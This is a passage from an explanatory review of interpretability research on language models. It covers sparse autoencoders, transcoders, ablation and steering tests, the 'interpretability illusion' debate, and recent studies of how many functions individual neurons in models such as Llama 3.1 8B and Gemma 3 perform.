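Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of sparse autoencoders, and Heap and colleagues call the common scores useful but insufficient. Some tests separate trained dictionaries from random controls. Board reconstruction from dictionaries scored 0.85 on the chess models and 0.01 on a random model. Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with fixed random directions was much worse than a trained one at controlling how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence.

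These successes are stronger evidence than a good average score because they come from tasks where researchers know what the model should represent. But the tasks are narrow, and a dictionary that captures chess positions may do worse on ordinary text.

Whether dictionaries are useful is a separate dispute. On the AxBench benchmark, they performed worse than simple methods for steering models. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a response mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), defends them. A direction can be useful for steering without being a feature of the network, and a feature may not be useful for steering.

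The failures of dictionaries are not evidence against superposition. Absorption, for instance, can occur even with two perpendicular directions.

### Putting a reconstruction back into the network

A direct test of a dictionary is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and see whether the network behaves the same. Explained variance is a poor substitute. In one case that Shi and colleagues review, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the output beyond the first token, while an autoencoder trained partly to preserve the model's output used only two.

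Transcoders extend this test from a layer's activation to its computation. They also simplify the connections between units. If latent i in one transcoder has value zᵢ and writes along vᵢ, its direct contribution to a later latent j, which reads along uⱼ, is

zᵢ × (vᵢ · uⱼ).

The second factor depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. The weight between two polysemantic neurons combines many possible connections.

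These formulas describe the replacement, which may work differently from the original layer. Some methods add "error nodes", which supply whatever the latents missed, so that the replacement matches the original exactly on a given prompt. In one 18-layer model, 39 per cent of the weighted paths from input to output passed through such nodes. The exact match is therefore weak evidence of how much the latents explain.

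### Ablation and steering

To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Ablation removes a unit's contribution, and steering adds to it or holds it at a chosen value. Ablating a mixed neuron should damage behaviour related to each of its functions.

The effect of ablating a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. Zero may be an unusual value for the neuron, and its average may be wrong for the particular text. In Llama-3.2-3B, Haider and colleagues found that zeroing a set of neurons raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by about 5 points from a baseline of 7. Replacing the values with averages raised it by 7.4 to 8.8 points. Part of the damage from an ablation may therefore come from the replacement value.

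Predicting a specific effect in advance and comparing it with a suitable control helps. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the weights to calculate which tokens each latent should make more likely. They removed latents that pointed clearly to a small group of related tokens. For comparison, they removed latents that had no such group but were active at the same position and wrote vectors of the same length. Removing the first kind changed the predicted token's score more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

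Only about a quarter of the latents in the Gemma-2 models met the criterion for a clear group of tokens. Liu and Deng also point out that what activates a latent is a separate question from what it writes. Likewise, a neuron that responds to both French and code may still have a single effect on later layers.

### Can an intervention wake an idle pathway?

Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that an intervention on a direction can succeed by activating a pathway the network does not normally use. In their example, hidden units H1 and H3 copy the input, while a third unit, H2, is always zero. The output is 2 × H2 + H3, so it normally equals the input, and H1 has no effect on it.

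Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. One way is to replace the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value when the input is 5. Another is to replace H3 in the same way.

| Case | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, direction replaced | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
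| Input 1, H3 replaced | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Both interventions produce the desired output, but replacing the direction works only by turning on H2, which no real input activates. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network carries the signal along that direction. Makelov and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion".

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and checks whether the remainder still has most of the effect. Wu and colleagues applied this test to H3, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly label H3 an illusion. They argue that such results are normal when representations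 are spread over several units.

The calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Rescaling that part to length 1 before replacing it gives the full output of 5 for both H3 and the suspicious direction. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in this network it makes the test accept both directions. With or without rescaling, the test fails to separate a normal pathway from an idle one here.

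A simpler check separates them. H3 takes the value 5 on ordinary inputs, whereas H2 stays at zero. Researchers can similarly record whether an intervention pushes any later unit outside its normal range.

The evidence from real models was also disputed. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues' interventions on single directions within layers of neurons changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. They relied instead on shifts in the scores of the two candidate answers. Wu and colleagues consider such a low rate a failure to find any relevant structure. The toy network shows that a successful intervention can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

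### From causal use to mechanism

A mechanistic explanation has to predict the results of interventions beyond those used to construct it. Current methods do this only partly. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Shi and colleagues review, the researchers judged that graphs of connected latents gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple components. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a language model with about 67 million parameters. They required that components marked as unimportant for an input could be removed in any combination with little effect on the output. When they allowed the method up to eight times as many components, the number it used stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000, which suggests less splitting than in the transcoders they compared it with. But a deliberate search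 still found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output.

### Showing that one unit has two functions

No single method is enough to show that a neuron serves both French and code, but a combination could.

1. **Response.** Collect French prose, English programs, programs with French comments, and texts with neither feature, each from several sources. The neuron should respond to French and code separately, and samples from its whole range should fit both descriptions.
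2. **Use.** On French prose, replace the neuron's value with one it normally has on texts with neither feature. Predictions that depend on French should get worse, and by more than when similarly active control neurons receive the same treatment. The same has to hold for programs and predictions that depend on code.
3. **Separate pathways.** Find the later units through which the neuron affects each kind of prediction. Blocking those for French should remove its effect on French and preserve its effect on code, and the reverse should also hold. This step is necessary because a neuron that merely signals "not ordinary English" could pass the other two.
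4. **Prediction.** Use the weights to predict an input on which the two functions will interfere, and then test it.

Ablating the French neuron in the Pythia models completed part of the second step for one function. The earlier car detector's false alarm for a cat beside a dog would be an example for the fourth step. Predicting an error of that kind from the weights and then observing it would be much stronger evidence of shared neurons than another set of examples that activate them.

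## How mixed the neurons of current language models are

By 2023, much of the field had decided that single neurons were too mixed to interpret and had turned to learned dictionaries. Several groups returned to single neurons in 2026, with newer models and better ways of finding the neurons that matter for a given output. They found that a few neurons can control some behaviours and that a neuron's strongest activations are often easy to describe. It is harder to tell how many functions each neuron has.

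### The neurons behind "is" and "are"

After "The parents", a language model should prefer "are" to "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make this choice in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. Some of their sentences were harder, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular but the nearest noun is plural.

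The model has about 459,000 neurons, too many to test one by one. Attribution estimates all their effects at once, using gradients. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. Here the output is the correct verb's lead, which is its score minus the score of the wrong verb. The attribution is

(value after "The parents" − value after "The parent") × gradient.

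If a neuron's value is 3 after the plural and 1 after the singular, and each extra unit adds 0.4 to the lead, its attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

The gradient can be misleading because later nonlinearities may respond differently to a large change than to a small one. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two values. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, which replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. Where the network multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient because each factor would otherwise get credit for the whole product. These approximations are used only to rank the neurons, and the tests of the resulting circuit use the original model.

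One test keeps the highest-ranked neurons (the circuit) and sets all the others to their average values. If the correct verb's lead is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron at its average, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9. The reverse test sets the circuit's neurons to their average values and keeps everything else, which should remove almost all of the lead if the circuit is good. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

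Earlier comparisons favoured dictionaries partly because they treated the coordinates of a layer's output as its neurons, instead of the activations that a weight matrix mixes to produce that output. No nonlinearity acts on the output coordinates separately, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger.

### From Dallas to Austin

To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons with high attribution for this question in the Instruct version of the same model. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer as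 expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not.

Across 50 questions of this kind, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

The interventions are good evidence that the model uses these neurons for the intermediate steps. The neat groups are weaker evidence about neurons in general, because the researchers chose these 23 neurons for their descriptions and left out the other 234. Even some of the chosen neurons seem to have wider functions. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'".

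A small circuit can also consist entirely of mixed neurons. In the two-neuron layer described at the start, neuron A responds to both French and code, and neuron B responds only to code. Suppose a researcher traces the circuit that distinguishes French prose from English prose. B is zero on all of these texts, so replacing its activation with its average changes nothing, while doing the same to A removes the signal. The circuit is therefore A alone, and it scores perfectly on both tests even though A also responds to code. To find that second function, the researcher would have to trace circuits for other tasks and check whether A appears in them.

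### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 open-source transcoders with the layers they imitate and found that many of the transcoders' latents are close copies of single neurons, although transcoders were meant to replace mixed neurons with cleaner units.

The comparison needs a reading direction for each neuron, which is less obvious in current models than in a ReLU network. Their neurons are gated, meaning that each one multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u:

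a = σ(g) × u.

The function σ is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. Strong activations are therefore approximately

g × u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²].

When the gate is open, the neuron's activation is strongly positive for inputs along the sum of its two weight vectors and strongly negative for inputs along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign.

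A latent counts here as a copy of a neuron if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's. Random directions in spaces this large are almost perpendicular, so chance matches are very unlikely. The table gives results for layers about two thirds of the way through several models.

| Model | Copies as a share of latents | Copies as a share of activations |
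|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |

Copies are a minority of the latents but are active more than ten times as often as the rest. Their share of the Gemma dictionaries rises with model size, partly because the larger models have more neurons per layer while all four dictionaries have about 262,000 latents.

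Shabalin and Piotrowski tested which latents were reproducible by training pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as reproducible if the other transcoder in the pair had one with similar reading and writing directions.

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that reappear | Copies of neurons | Copies that reappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
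| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten copies reappear at every size. In the largest transcoder, only about 1 per cent of the other latents reappear, but these 11,500 latents are slightly more than half of all those that do. Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary that only copies correspond stably to something in the layer is therefore too strong, at least for large transcoders.

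Another test used the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each of a layer's outputs changes with each of its inputs. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the real layer's. The copies alone gave about the same figure, and all the other latents together gave only about 0.05. This test somewhat favours copies, because the layer's Jacobian is a sum of one term per neuron. A latent for a feature shared among many neurons might match that sum poorly even if the network uses the feature. The whole transcoder's low score is harder to explain away, since it means that the transcoder responds to small changes in its input quite differently from the real layer.

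The number of copies also depends on how the latents are initialized. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the latents' reading directions to those of neurons, the share of latents that ended with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 per cent. Training reached the same loss faster. If such different dictionaries can reach the same loss, the proportion of copies is weak evidence of how many functions a neuron has.

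### Predicting well and reconstructing badly

Neurons can also replace the layer without a dictionary. For each token, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most strongly active neurons in each layer, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero. This worked badly by itself, and in Gemma 3 4B the reconstructed output was worse than a constant average would have been.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The corrected neurons still reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately than transcoders did. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without affecting the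 model's behaviour.

The comparison may favor the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, and the open-source transcoders apparently were not trained to do so. Still, the result shows that a few strongly active neurons carry most of the information the model needs to predict the next token. They could do this even if each neuron had many functions, as long as different neurons were strongly active on different texts.

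### The sorting test

A sorting test measures how well the examples that activate a unit belong together. An automated judge receives examples from different units and must assign further examples to the correct unit. The task is easy if a unit's examples share a clear theme.

Neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder latents when Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations. When they sampled from the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents'. A neuron's activations across that range often formed several coherent clusters.

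Neuron A shows how this can happen. Its value is 2 on programs with French comments and 1 on French prose or programs with English comments. Its top examples are therefore all programs with French comments, which are easy to recognise as a group. Only the weaker examples show that French and code each activate it separately. Transcoder copies partly avoid this problem because they are more selective. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical copy was active about a third as often as its neuron.

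A unit can also score high while having more than one function. For example, a judge that has seen a unit respond to both cats and cars can correctly assign a new picture of a car to that unit, as long as the competing units respond to other things.

### Two-word phrases and the colour red

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons on rare, specific features. In dense models, the neurons that best detected Shabalin and Piotrowski's 1,500 two-word phrases were almost never most active on the phrase itself. The best transcoder latents were most active on the phrase itself for 75.6 per cent of the phrases.

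The usual measure of detection barely showed this difference. The neurons' average score was 0.988, meaning that the phrase activated the neuron more strongly than a comparison token did 98.8 per cent of the time. But if a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the comparison tokens are typical, then for each occurrence of the phrase, about 1,200 other tokens activate the neuron more strongly. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, neurons matched or beat transcoders in every model tested, but that result has the same weakness.

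The phrases suggest that several neurons together represent each one, as in the early layers of the Pythia models, where the sum of three mixed neurons picked out "social security". Copies of neurons were also rare in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons may be more mixed there, although the number of copies in those layers varies with the training method.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a more direct example of mixing when Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". The model activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had other functions, and no neuron in that layer was dedicated to the colour. The transcoder had latents for "red" that combined two to four neurons. When such a latent was active, a neuron's activations formed a separate cluster. This is a single case, and Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model itself treats the features their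 transcoders found as units.

### Communities of neurons

Tracing one behaviour at a time does not show whether the same neurons work together on other texts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring groups of neurons without choosing the behaviours in advance. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and used attribution to pick the five most important neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that were important together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities.

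On new prompts, the researchers checked whether removing a community changed the prediction. They also checked whether the prediction stayed the same when they kept the community and removed nearly all the other neurons in the same layers. For this second test, they required that removing all the neurons in those layers changed the prediction, because almost any group would seem sufficient in layers that contribute nothing.

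One community of neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". It has six neurons, one in each of six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but without the community it becomes "crucial". Across 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four neurons that are important for a large share of all prompts gave 0.053.

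The six neurons partly duplicate one another. Removing any one of them had almost no effect, although one nearly reproduced the group's effect by itself. A test that removes a single neuron can therefore miss a function that others also perform. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Thousands of other communities complete common phrases, suppress particular words, close brackets or do arithmetic. For 10.3 per cent of the new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed all the tests in at least one layer, compared with about 3 per cent for communities with shuffled members. In 3.3 per cent of prompts, one community did so across at least twelve layers. The rest of the model is still intact in these tests, so passing them does not show that a community explains the whole prediction. The remaining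 90 per cent of prompts may depend on larger groups of neurons, or the search may have missed the right small groups.

The "an" community looks very specialised, since 99.7 per cent of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed the tests ended in "an". But this describes the six neurons as a group. If one of them also worked with other neurons on another task, the group would fail the sufficiency test on that task, and those prompts would not be counted. The algorithm also assigns each neuron to only one community in each division of the network. Shilov and colleagues combined six divisions, which allows some overlap, but they acknowledge that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms that the method separates.

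They speculate that frequent computations that need exact answers, such as grammatical agreement, may get their own small groups of neurons because this reduces interference. That would fit the capacity argument that the most important features get their own dimensions, but frequent behaviours are also easier to find with the search.

### One main function?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) addressed more directly how many functions a neuron has. For neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the researchers traced which earlier units activated each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped these traces into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Some had several, and Tigges and colleagues call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

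Grouping by causal role is better than grouping by topic, because a neuron can perform the same function in texts about different topics. Shilov and colleagues describe 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that add numbers but also help to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. A list of top examples could make such a neuron look mixed, even though it does addition every time.

Tigges and colleagues also wrote descriptions of the neurons and gave them to a judge model, which used them to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. As with the scores for GPT-2's neurons, a comparison with random text may miss descriptions that are slightly wrong.

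The results mostly concern strong activations, which seem to matter most. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. However, a small average rise can hide large errors on rare inputs. One of the model's neurons, for example, usually responds to Colorado but occasionally responds to tornadoes.

It is also unclear how far the 92.2 per cent figure applies to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so many neurons still act together in a large model. In two mixture-of-experts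 models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Neither the share nor the number measures how many functions a neuron has.

The boldest claim that neurons are mostly unmixed comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata, who also worked on *Zoom In*. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90 per cent of its units have one main function and another 7 per cent or so have two related functions, counting each sign of a neuron as a separate unit. These figures depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single function.

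Cammarata attributes much apparent mixing to neurons coming to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". The last phrase does not contain "iy", so the pairing looks arbitrary, but each step makes sense. On this view, a network short of neurons gives them broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, and does not combine unrelated ones.

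Cammarata also rejects the best-known circuit evidence for superposition, the car detector in InceptionV1 that feeds dog neurons. According to the essay, no later neuron uses the combination that would recover the car signal. If so, the circuit shows a feature spreading over other neurons but not the decoding that superposition requires. Nearly all the neurons in the network's last layer became easy to interpret after improvements to its design, with no change in its size or training data. By the test used earlier for accidental mixing, the network's size did not make the original mixing necessary, although "easy to interpret" is partly a matter of judgement.

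In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. One decomposition of a model's weights also had fewer active components than neurons. These are reasons to doubt that neurons share functions on a large scale, but they don't account for the mixed neurons for "red".

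### Two functions on different occasions

A gated neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever activated it. Therefore, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes "John" more likely for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the name of the author of the fourth Gospel.

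A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. This suggests that mixed contributions rarely interfere within a single neuron on ordinary text. A neuron could still have one function on French prose and another on code, because each can occur without the other, and sharing a neuron works best under that condition.

How useful neurons are in practice is a separate question from how mixed they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

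The choice of texts limits all of these estimates. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Tigges and Cammarata, proposes testing neurons on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one function on web pages might have another on these inputs.
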